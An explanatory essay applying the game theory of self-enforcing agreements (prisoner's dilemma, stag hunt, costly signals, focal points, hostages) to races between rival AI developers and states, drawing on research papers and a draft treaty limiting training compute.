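# Self-enforcing agreements between rival AI developers or states that have no record of cooperation

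## Why a first agreement between rivals is hard to start and to keep

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of self-interest, because the other parties' response, or some other consequence of breaking it, would leave that party worse off. No court or police force enforces it. Economists have studied such agreements between buyers and sellers and among firms that fix prices. Scholars of international relations apply the same ideas to arms control, since no court can compel a great power. These ideas are now relevant to frontier AI, the most capable current AI systems, because the companies and states that build them are rivals with little or no history of keeping agreements with one another.

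Two AI developers, whether companies or states, might each believe that a slower pace would leave more time for safety work, and each might be willing to slow down if it were sure that the other would. If they have never made an agreement before, neither has any past conduct by which to judge the other. An agreement that would last for decades once both had slowed down may still never begin, because neither may dare to slow down without that assurance.

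According to the economist Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party ends such an agreement if and only if what it gains by stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. In a book chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) added that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement after it discovers the violation. The only penalty for cheating is therefore the loss of future cooperation, and that penalty is small if cooperation was not worth much or if discovery comes late. Game theorists express the same idea through the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by departing alone. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), who studied unwritten bargains between firms and employees, took from Robert Aumann the view that an equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement.

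### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose each developer can either race, which means developing at full speed, or hold back. Each developer then faces four possible outcomes, and the payoff from each has a traditional name. The numbers below are illustrative.

| What happens to a party | Name of the payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races while the other holds back | Temptation | 5 | 3 |
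| Both hold back | Reward | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | Punishment | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | Sucker's payoff | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because even a side that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

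The stag hunt, also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma, differs only in that the reward exceeds the temptation. Each party now does best by matching the other, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. An agreement to hold back needs no punishment to sustain it, but each side must be confident enough in the other to take the risk. With the numbers in the table, holding back is worthwhile if a party thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will hold back too.

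### When repetition makes cooperation hold

Real rivals meet more than once, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives each side something to lose later. The usual way to exploit this is a trigger strategy, in which a side cooperates until the other defects (breaks the agreement) and then withdraws cooperation, for a time or for good.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is the weight a party gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is lower if the party is impatient or if there may be no next round. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ).

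Suppose both sides follow the harshest trigger strategy, which answers one defection by racing for ever. Going on cooperating is worth reward/(1 − δ). Defecting brings the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round, which is worth temptation + δ × punishment/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Both sides must be more patient if the threat is milder. If the injured side races for only two rounds and then forgives, δ must be at least about 0.62. Slow detection also raises the minimum. A defector who can race for two rounds before the other side notices collects the temptation payoff twice, so even the threat of permanent racing deters defection only if δ is about 0.71 or more.

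The threat also works only if there is no known last round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces a new competitor in each of twenty markets and wants to deter later ones by fighting early ones. In the last market it has no later competitor to deter, so it will not fight. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth market would deter no one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round fails for the same reason.

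Under the folk theorem, if nobody knows which round will be the last and the parties are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own against hostile rivals can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Mutual restraint is one such outcome, but Friedman and Oprea point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012) that patient players can just as easily sustain defection in every round, and many other patterns. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict whether anyone will choose it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, two of the theorem's best-known contributors, called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" for its lack of sharp predictions (quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, 2011).

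### The belief threshold

One way to get further is to ask how confident a party must be before cooperating is worth the risk. Suppose it considers only two plans, the permanent trigger strategy and racing in every round, and believes that its rival has picked one of the same two. At a discount factor of 0.8, the payoffs above add up over the whole future to these totals:

| | Rival follows the trigger strategy | Rival always races |
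|---|---|---|
| Follow the trigger strategy | 15 | 4 |
| Always race | 9 | 5 |

The trigger strategy earns 6 more than racing if the rival is cooperative, but 1 less if the rival always races, because the party cooperates in the first round while the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival is cooperative, the two strategies have equal expected payoffs when 6*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/7. This is the belief threshold, the lowest probability that the other side will cooperate at which cooperating first is worth the risk.

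At a discount factor of 0.6, the gain from cooperating with a cooperative rival shrinks to 1 and the loss against a racing one is still 1, so the threshold rises to 1/2. At 0.9 the threshold is 1/17. At 0.5, where the trigger condition is only just met, the threshold is 1, so a party would need to be certain that its rival would cooperate. An agreement can therefore meet the trigger condition and still fail to start. At 0.6 it would hold once both sides were in it, but a party that gave its rival a 40% chance of cooperating would be right to race.

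The totals in the table also form a stag hunt. When the parties are patient, repeating a prisoner's dilemma produces a game with a good equilibrium, in which both cooperate, and a bad one, in which both defect. Trust then becomes the obstacle, because each party does better by cooperating only if the other is likely enough to cooperate too. In laboratory games, people tend to cooperate less as this required likelihood, the belief threshold, rises.

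### What a party cannot know in the first round

Parties with a history can estimate *p* from each other's conduct. Without one, they face the first-round problem, which has three parts.

A party may not know which equilibrium the other expects. Both may prefer restraint and be patient enough to keep it up, yet still race because each expects the other to. The folk theorem implies that many agreements are possible, which makes this problem worse. Two developers who both want to slow down could settle on many different speeds and many definitions of a breach, and each has its own preference. A long future gives each more to gain from an agreement but also more reason to hold out for better terms.

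Each party may also be unsure what kind of rival it faces. The rival may be too impatient for any trigger strategy to restrain it, or it may value victory so much, or fear an accident so little, that racing is its best choice whatever anyone else does. Talk helps much less with this problem than with coordination. An announcement can be enough when both parties want restraint and only need to settle on the same version of it, but a party that intends to race has strong reason to make the same announcement.

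The last difficulty is that a single defection may be decisive, leaving no later round in which to punish it. Suppose that a defection has some probability of winning outright, after which the winner collects 5 in every round. With a discount factor of 0.8, outright victory is worth 25, a failed defection is worth 9, and continued cooperation is worth 15. Defecting is then the better choice whenever the chance of outright victory exceeds 3/8, even if the rival is certain to cooperate. Greater patience raises this threshold only slightly, and never above one half, because a more patient party also places more value on the future gains from victory.

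Critics of AI agreements rely mainly on this possibility. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Breakout is a secret advance by one party while the others keep to the limit. The commentator Hunter Ash compares AI with nuclear weapons. A state can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, and its ability to fire back deters others. But if superintelligence is dangerous in itself, building it is the same act as using it, so a state that kept its promise not to build it has no way to retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both arguments in order to dispute them.

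How decisive a breakout would be is uncertain. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the problem as a repeated game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Two countries invest in each round, and each round carries some chance that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the thinking that matters to an economy or an army) arrives and ends the game. If that chance is small, the trigger strategy works much as usual, provided that both sides do better in the rounds before then by showing restraint than by racing. As the chance grows, the prize for arriving first matters more and the threat of later punishment matters less. A rival could also act before the breakout succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions Aschenbrenner's apparent assumption that the United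 States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. If such a war is likely, breakout is less tempting.

### Which game the AI race is

The LessWrong post itself argues that the risk of catastrophe changes which game the two sides are playing. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, the payoff is zero. If only one builds, it wins unless it loses control of its system, which would be catastrophic for both sides. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, with the same risk of losing control. The payoff for losing the race is the negative of the payoff for winning it.

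When the probability of catastrophe is low, building alone is better than a joint pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to build alone shrinks as the probability rises, and reaches zero when the value of winning times the chance of staying in control equals the harm of catastrophe times the chance of losing control. Above that point the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a probability of 10%, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. If it is 99 times as bad, the switch comes at 1%. Ash claimed that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%, but with these payoffs that is true only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

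The post also notes that the switching point, and so which game the parties are in, does not depend on how bad it is to lose. It treats this as an answer to Ash's fear of a rival's victory, but the answer is only partial, because how bad it is to lose still affects how much the parties must trust each other once they are in a stag hunt. The table gives the belief thresholds that follow from the post's payoffs, with catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good.

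| Probability of catastrophe | Threshold if losing is as bad as winning is good | Threshold if losing is as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Just above the switching point, a party must be almost certain that its rival will cooperate, so being in a stag hunt is less reassuring than it sounds. Some states may well belong in the right-hand column. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states care above all about their own survival, so being at a rival's mercy is among the worst outcomes. In its example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese domination and loss of control equally bad, so it builds.

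Katzke and Futerman nevertheless conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it invites a preventive attack, makes loss of control both more likely and more deadly, and gives whoever runs the winning project enough power to end democracy at home. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody build it. They add that a state needs less confidence as the gap in value between joint restraint and joint racing widens. That holds if the gap widens because a race has become more dangerous for its winner, but if it widens because losing has become more frightening, the state needs more confidence, as the right-hand column shows.

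Other models put the dividing line elsewhere, mostly because they define holding back differently. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that holds back still develops AI at a normal pace and may still come first, so racing against a rival that holds back only improves a country's odds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the value of those better odds exceeds the shared harm from a risky system, and a stag-hunt coordination game if it does not. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Restraint can then be stable if the shared harm is more than a fifth of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. For holding back to be worthwhile, a country must think the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least the value of the better odds divided by the shared harm. If the harm is twice that value, the threshold is 50%.

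*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), also considers cases where one side is ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In its model of a winner-takes-all contest between equal rivals with little technological uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome if the rivals consider catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a trust game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When one side is well ahead, the leader may pause because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees its only opportunity to win. In a companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest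 the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds room for cooperation only after adding existential risk. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that "arms race" is the right description, since going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish party. There is fair agreement that a large enough shared danger changes the rivals' incentives. The dispute is over whether the danger is that large and whether decision-makers believe it is.

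The 10% figure depends on several assumptions. The model assumes that a lone builder is sure to succeed and that the first superintelligence settles the outcome permanently, so a second project adds no danger. If the loser's system could also cause catastrophe, pausing becomes attractive over a wider range, and at high enough risk a party would pause even alone, as the post's author says in reply to a reader. Other assumptions favor pausing: that it has no drawbacks, although a slower pace would also delay whatever good AI might do, and that no third party uses the time to catch up. Another reader objected that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death may value winning far more than their countries do.

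The assumption most likely to fail is that both sides see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues assume it, and Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to later work. Suppose, with the post's payoffs, that one developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%. For the doubter, building alone is worth +0.5 and a joint pause is worth zero, so it builds whatever the other does. Expecting this, the worried developer builds too, because being beaten is worth −2.6 to it and racing is worth −1.8. A worried developer pauses only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause, so even two equally worried developers will race if each thinks the other is more than 56% likely to be a doubter.

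The doubter still prefers a joint pause, with a payoff of 0, to a joint race, with a payoff of −0.45, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the game could be repeated, a trigger strategy (the threat to race in later rounds if it defects) would restrain it at any discount factor above about 0.53. But in this model the first superintelligence ends the game, so the threat does not deter a party that expects to have won by then.

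## Theories of how cooperation begins: small steps, costly signals and focal points

Rivals can begin with dealings so small that neither could gain or lose much, even if no threat of later punishment would restrain them. The economist Thomas Schelling gave this advice in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) to parties who could not be sure of dealing with each other again. He also thought that rivals could settle on limits so obvious that each expects the other to choose them. Other writers have looked for actions that only a trustworthy party would take.

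### Small steps

In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays second has reason to keep the money, and the other, foreseeing this, won't pay first. If they instead take turns, each making a hundred payments of $10,000, each can "try the other's good faith for a small price" and stop as soon as the other stops. Neither risks more than one payment at a time, and a party that cheats loses the other's future payments.

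The last payment is still a weak point. If both parties know which payment is last, the backward reasoning in the chain-store example could lead them to cheat on the earlier ones too. But if each payment is small, there is little to gain by cheating on the last one, so a little goodwill, or some doubt about which payment is last, may be enough to sustain the arrangement.

The economist Joel Watson modelled the idea formally in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999). Two partners each doubt whether the other would gain from lasting cooperation. They jointly set the stakes at each point, and each separately decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria found in Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the stakes start low and grow, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two good partners can reach full cooperation however pessimistic they were at first.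 The 1999 paper lets the partners renegotiate the stakes as they go, and untrustworthy partners then take longer to reveal themselves. One plausible reason is that partners who can renegotiate will raise the stakes as soon as things go well, which gives an untrustworthy partner more reason to wait.

A two-step example shows when a party that would betray a large agreement reveals this in a small one. The payoffs come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), which sets out a game devised by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. A trustworthy party has stag-hunt payoffs and an untrustworthy one has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Each party knows its own type but not the other's.

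| What happens to a party | Trustworthy party | Untrustworthy party |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other races | −1 | −1 |

Suppose each party thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy. With a single large agreement, a trustworthy party expects a payoff of −0.4 from holding back and 0.2 from racing, so it races. It would hold back only if it thought the chance was at least 50%.

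Suppose a smaller agreement comes first, with all payoffs scaled down, and each side sees what the other did before the large agreement begins. A trustworthy party holds back in the large agreement only if its rival held back in the small one. The table shows the total payoff each type expects from both agreements if trustworthy rivals hold back in the small one and untrustworthy rivals race.

| Size of first step, relative to the second | Trustworthy: hold back | Trustworthy: race | Untrustworthy: betray at once | Untrustworthy: wait for the large step |
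|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

When the first step is half the size of the second, the untrustworthy party betrays at once, because waiting would mean giving up a gain now and risking a loss to a rival that betrays first, for a 20% chance of a larger gain. The trustworthy party does not betray, so two trustworthy parties identify each other and go on to the large agreement. If the first step is only a tenth the size of the second, the untrustworthy party does better to cooperate and wait. If the two steps are the same size, even a trustworthy party won't take the risk.

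With these payoffs, if the probability *p* that the rival is trustworthy is below one half, the first step must be between 2*p* and 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*) times the size of the second. When *p* is 20%, the first step must be 40% to 67% of the second. The range is 20% to 25% when *p* is 10%, and 10% to about 11% when *p* is 5%. A suitable first step always exists, as Watson's result would suggest, but deeply distrustful parties have very little room for error in choosing it. They would also need a fair idea of how much the other side distrusts them.

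Greater trust makes it harder to expose a cheat early. A party that expects its rival to be trustworthy also expects to gain more by betraying it later, so the first step must be larger to tempt a cheat into defecting right away.

Small steps help most when a party is unsure what kind of rival it faces. They also make an early defection less dangerous, since neither side can win outright by cheating on a small agreement. They do little to help the parties choose among the many possible agreements, and they require the parties to agree on a schedule as well. The first step must also resemble the large agreement closely enough that a rival who would cheat on the large one would be tempted to cheat on the small one. A developer that keeps a promise to share safety research has shown little about whether it would stop a training run that was about to put it ahead.

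### Costly signals

Holding back in a well-chosen first step is a costly signal, an act that a trustworthy party is willing to take but an untrustworthy one is unwilling to imitate. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such signals depend on trustworthy parties being more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the example with 20% trust, a trustworthy party will take a first step of up to 67%, while an untrustworthy one would imitate it only up to 40%. Both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but an untrustworthy party that holds back also gives up a gain from exploiting its rival, which a trustworthy party values less than cooperation.

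In a 2005 book, Kydd went further and concluded that states that seek only security can find a suitable set of signals no matter how mistrustful they are at first. This contradicts offensive realism, a school of international relations which holds that states must assume the worst of each other. Offensive realists object that any signal a hostile state would not imitate is too dangerous for a fearful honest state to send. Kydd's range of intermediate stakes answers this objection in theory, but Yoder and Haynes found less cooperation in the laboratory than the model predicts, especially when trust was low.

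*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) argues that models of reassurance make it look too easy. A rising state may cooperate only because others can still constrain it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when it is stronger. For instance, an AI developer that is behind its rivals gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit it could not reach for another year.

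Many signals are also dangerous for honest senders. A state that disarms becomes easier to attack whatever its intentions, so honest states hesitate to send such signals, and a hostile state that sends none doesn't stand out. Yoder adds that observers may misread the motive for an act. When a company postpones a model, its rivals may not know whether it was worried about safety, short of computing power or waiting for a better moment to sell. The delay is evidence of restraint only if the company would have gained by going ahead and its rivals can tell that it would have.

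In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a programme of signals for the Cold War called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, then takes a series of small conciliatory steps, announcing each one beforehand and carrying it out on schedule. It invites the other side to respond in kind but doesn't make any step conditional on a response. The steps should be easy to verify and should never weaken the initiator's ability to retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, later steps can be bolder.

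Announcing a step in advance helps the rival interpret it, which reduces the problem of motive, and the rule about retaliation guards against a decisive betrayal. But a step small enough to be safe even if the rival doesn't respond may also be small enough for an untrustworthy party to copy. Osgood relied on a series of steps because an impostor might imitate one concession but would lose more by continuing. The United States and the Soviet Union made reciprocal nuclear cuts in 1991 that began with a unilateral announcement.

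A nuclear power can make many concessions and still be able to retaliate. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to this spare capacity is its lead over rivals, which it can give up only once. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A unilateral pause of one month would use up about a sixth of that lead. The side that is behind could not make a comparable offer because it has no lead to give up.

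A signal that becomes public can have lasting effects. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a long rivalry in which one side may send a costly reassurance to the other. When the cost is in an intermediate range, well-meaning senders send it only some of the time, and only after alarming private experience. Ill-meaning senders imitate them often enough to keep the receiver in doubt. Even a small chance that the exchange will leak can turn private experience into a public reputation, and the relationship can then settle permanently into peace or conflict. Two developers with no shared record might therefore gain a lot from a public first exchange that succeeds, and lose as much from one that fails.

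### Focal points

Trustworthy parties may still fail to agree because too many agreements are open to them. Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. Two people who will win a prize if they name the same positive whole number typically choose 1, according to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, an online biography. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if no time or place had been set, many people say noon at the clock at Grand Central Terminal. Such an answer is a focal point, an outcome on which people converge because each expects the other to notice it. Grand Central is a better meeting place than many others only because of that expectation.

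Focal points can also settle mild conflicts of interest. Suppose two people win money only if both say "heads" or both say "tails". One wins more from heads, and the other wins more from tails. Most people say heads, even those who would earn more from tails, because they see no way to get the other player to choose tails. Similarly, if two developers want slightly different limits, either might accept a limit that favors the other if it is the only one that both can expect to hold.

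Schelling thought the same principle explained why some limits survive in war. A retreating army can make a stand at a river because both sides can see that the retreat might end there. If the army gives up the river, no later line is as convincing. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" leaves the enemies to work out how much, where and in what circumstances. The first breach of a total ban is also unmistakable, whereas slightly exceeding a partial limit looks like another step along a scale, and each side may wonder where the other will stop.

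Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining*, a 1956 article that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses the example of a wage claim. It is hard to imagine a union staking everything on an odd fraction of a cent, because a neighbouring figure would do as well, while a round $2.00 or a principle such as profit sharing gives it a position it can defend. Schelling also described how an opponent can weaken a commitment by making its terms ambiguous, until nobody can say exactly what would count as keeping it.

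Total abstention would be the simplest limit for AI developers, but it is unclear what they would abstain from. "No superintelligence" is as short as "no gas", but a developer may not know how close it is to superintelligence, whereas a soldier knows whether he has used gas. Other limits would have to apply earlier in development, to something that rivals can observe.

The draft treaty limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are round numbers, which helps them serve as focal points, and compute leaves physical traces because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute would produce dangerous capabilities. Algorithms and data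 also improve each year, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable systems. The treaty would let its governing body revise the limit, which is sensible risk management but makes it a weaker focal point, because if 10²⁴ can become 3 × 10²³, each side has reason to argue for a different number.

Developers have also already exceeded the figure. The draft puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, at about 5 × 10²⁴. A limit of "nothing larger than the largest existing model" might be more prominent, because everyone has reason to notice it. But it would preserve the leader's advantage, so a rival that is behind would resist it.

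A capability limit, such as a ban on systems that can carry out AI research without human help, would address the danger more directly but be easier to dispute. Rivals could argue about which tests count and how much human help would exempt a system, and a developer might discover only after training a model that it had exceeded the limit. New ways of prompting can make an old model perform much better, as Scher and colleagues note, so a company could even exceed the limit without any further training.

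Release dates are the easiest limit to observe, since anyone can see whether a company has put a model on sale before an agreed day. But a company can keep a model from the public and use it internally to build the next one, so a release limit restrains competition for customers more than it restrains a race to superintelligence. It might serve as a first step between companies, because a breach would be obvious and rarely decisive. Compute is a better candidate for a lasting limit because it is more closely tied to the danger and outsiders can count it if they can find the chips.

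### Conditional promises

A conditional promise, "I will if you will", is an attempt to remove the risk of going first. Suppose two developers each promise to hold back for exactly as long as the other does, the promises take effect only when both have made them, and each developer can see immediately whether the other is complying. With the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the only possible outcomes are 3 each if both promise and 1 each if either refuses. Neither developer can end up holding back alone, which rules out both the sucker's payoff and the temptation payoff. Neither can lose by promising, so the belief threshold falls to zero.

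The result depends on detecting a breach in time to respond. Suppose each side has only some chance of detecting a secret breach before the cheat benefits from it. If the victim detects it in time, both sides race and get 1 each; otherwise, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. The belief threshold then depends on the chance of timely detection, even if neither side counts the value of future rounds.

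| Chance of detecting a breach in time | Lowest probability of the rival's compliance at which complying is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% |

Below 50%, a party does better by promising and then cheating, even if it is certain the other will comply. A conditional promise that nobody can check therefore leaves both parties in the original prisoner's dilemma.

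A conditional offer can also persuade a party that has little interest in acting. Schelling describes two projects, each of which costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A would carry out neither, so B pays for both. If B instead offers to do one provided that A does the other, and can credibly threaten to do neither, A gets benefits of 4 for a cost of 3 and accepts. But A has reason to doubt the threat, because B would still gain by doing a project alone. A developer that is worried about catastrophe might make a similar offer to one that is less worried, but it would face the same problem, because others know that it values safety work enough to do some of it regardless.

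Conditional promises also make it harder to learn whether the other party is hostile. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* models a receiver that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The more strictly it does so, the more reason a hostile party has to behave well, and the less the receiver learns from that good behaviour. A looser response makes cooperation more informative but obtains less of it from hostile parties. Osgood's unconditional steps therefore reveal more about the other party than a strict conditional promise does, but give a hostile one less reason to cooperate. Developers that mainly need restraint for a limited period may prefer the promise, while those that expect to depend on each other after defection becomes harder to detect have more need to know whether the others are hostile.

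When there are more than two developers, it also matters how many must hold back before a conditional promise takes effect. If each promises to hold back only when all the others do, a single holdout can prevent the agreement from starting. If most are enough, the agreement can start without the holdout, which can then race while the others hold back. AI companies have offered to match one another's pledges, but this is a weaker conditional promise because each company judges for itself what counts as a match.

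### Whether fast AI progress leaves time for small steps

All of these methods except focal points depend on observing what a rival does, and small steps depend on doing so repeatedly. AI may advance too quickly for repeated observation. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and say that AI systems doing this research might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Two governments that began annual exchanges in 2027 and wanted three satisfactory ones before accepting binding limits would be ready only around 2030.

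The rivals could take shorter steps. Confidence depends on how many times each side has seen the other comply when tempted to cheat, and a month can provide such an occasion as well as a year can. But each step should last at least as long as the detection lag, the time between a defection and its discovery by the other side. If it takes three months to find a hidden data center, three consecutive monthly steps may all look successful while the rival is cheating on every one.

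A shorter step usually puts less at stake, and the two-step example shows that a very small step doesn't reveal who is untrustworthy. Fast AI progress partly offsets this. If a month of racing brings as much advantage as a year once did, a developer that holds back for a month gives up as much, and so sends as strong a signal, as one that held back for a year used to. But the same speed makes an undetected breach more dangerous. The reply therefore succeeds only if developers and governments can shorten the detection lag about as fast as AI progress speeds up.

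The draft treaty shortens some steps of this kind. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has up to ten days to answer a question about its compliance. Scher and colleagues would require it to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and they think even five days may be too long. But these deadlines apply once the agreement is in force, and the suggested process for starting it is slower.

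In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure channels, notify each other before major training runs, and make annual confidential disclosures about their most consequential systems, including each system's purpose and the locations and capacities of data centers. In the third, they negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are used. The full restrictions do not take effect until the fourth stage, when training above 10²⁴ operations is banned, research is controlled, and all chips except small clusters are moved to monitored facilities. The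 last two stages cover the work needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, its introduction.

The first three stages of this sequence require too little to test trustworthiness, and the step up to the fourth is too large. A government that meant to race could comply with nearly everything in the first three without slowing its own training, then withdraw or cheat when the fourth began. The early stages are more useful as preparation for a conditional promise, because tracked chips and tested inspection methods raise the chance of detecting a breach in time. A trial suspension of the largest training runs for a month or two, under the inspection methods developed in the third stage, would provide an intermediate step before the fourth. A racing government would have to give up something it valued, and if one side cheated, the other would have lost weeks rather than years.

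## Hostages, sabotage threats and other forms of shared vulnerability

A hostage is something valuable that a party places, or leaves, within the other's power and would lose by defecting. It can make an agreement hold between rivals that have learned nothing about each other, whereas small steps and costly signals work by letting them learn, which takes time. Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the ancients exchanged hostages, and he saw the nuclear balance of terror as the same practice on a vast scale, because each side's population lives within reach of the other's missiles. The giver of a hostage doesn't have to be honest, or be thought honest by the holder, as long as both know that the giver badly wants to keep what it has put at risk.

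The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He distinguished commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments. For example, a supplier that builds a factory useful to only one customer puts itself in that customer's power, so it may refuse to build unless the customer also puts something at risk.

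### How much a hostage must be worth

Suppose a party has given a hostage that it values at *H* and would lose with probability *q* if it defected. It does better to keep the agreement when

*q* × *H* > gain from defection.

With the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a party gains 2 by racing if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. If the hostage is worth 3 and a party that races has an 80% chance of losing it, the expected penalty is 2.4, which exceeds both gains.

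| What the party does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with no hostage at risk | 5 | 1 |
| Races, with the hostage at risk | 2.6 | −1.4 |

The party now does best by holding back, whatever its rival does. If both have given such hostages, both hold back even in a single round, and the belief threshold is zero. If a defector has only a 50% chance of losing the hostage, the hostage must be worth more than 4 to have this effect.

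An honest party might lose its hostage too, because the holder makes a mistake or invents a breach. The deterrent then depends on how much more likely a cheater is to lose its hostage than an honest party. If a cheater loses the hostage 80% of the time and an honest party 20% of the time, the hostage must be worth more than 2/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 3.3. It must also be worth less than 10. At 10, an honest party would expect to lose 2, which is its entire gain from cooperation (3 instead of 1), so it would have no reason to join.

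If the hostage passes to the injured party, it also serves as compensation, which makes it safer to risk being betrayed. But a holder that profits from the hostage has more reason to claim a breach. An online summary of Williamson's article raises the broader objection that the holder will destroy or return a hostage as suits it at the time, regardless of what the parties agreed. The probability *q* therefore depends on the holder's interests as well as on detection. The best hostage is worth a great deal to the giver and nothing to the holder, and the holder can destroy it without harm to itself. A bank deposit comes close, but if a court had to make the bank pay, the agreement would no longer be self-enforcing.

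A decisive breakout is harder to deter. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.8, outright victory is worth 25 and continued cooperation 15, so a party sure of winning will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than 10. A winner that dominated its rival could also take the hostage back. The holder therefore has to act within the response window, the period in which a response to the breakout can still matter.

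### Power over each other and exposure to one disaster

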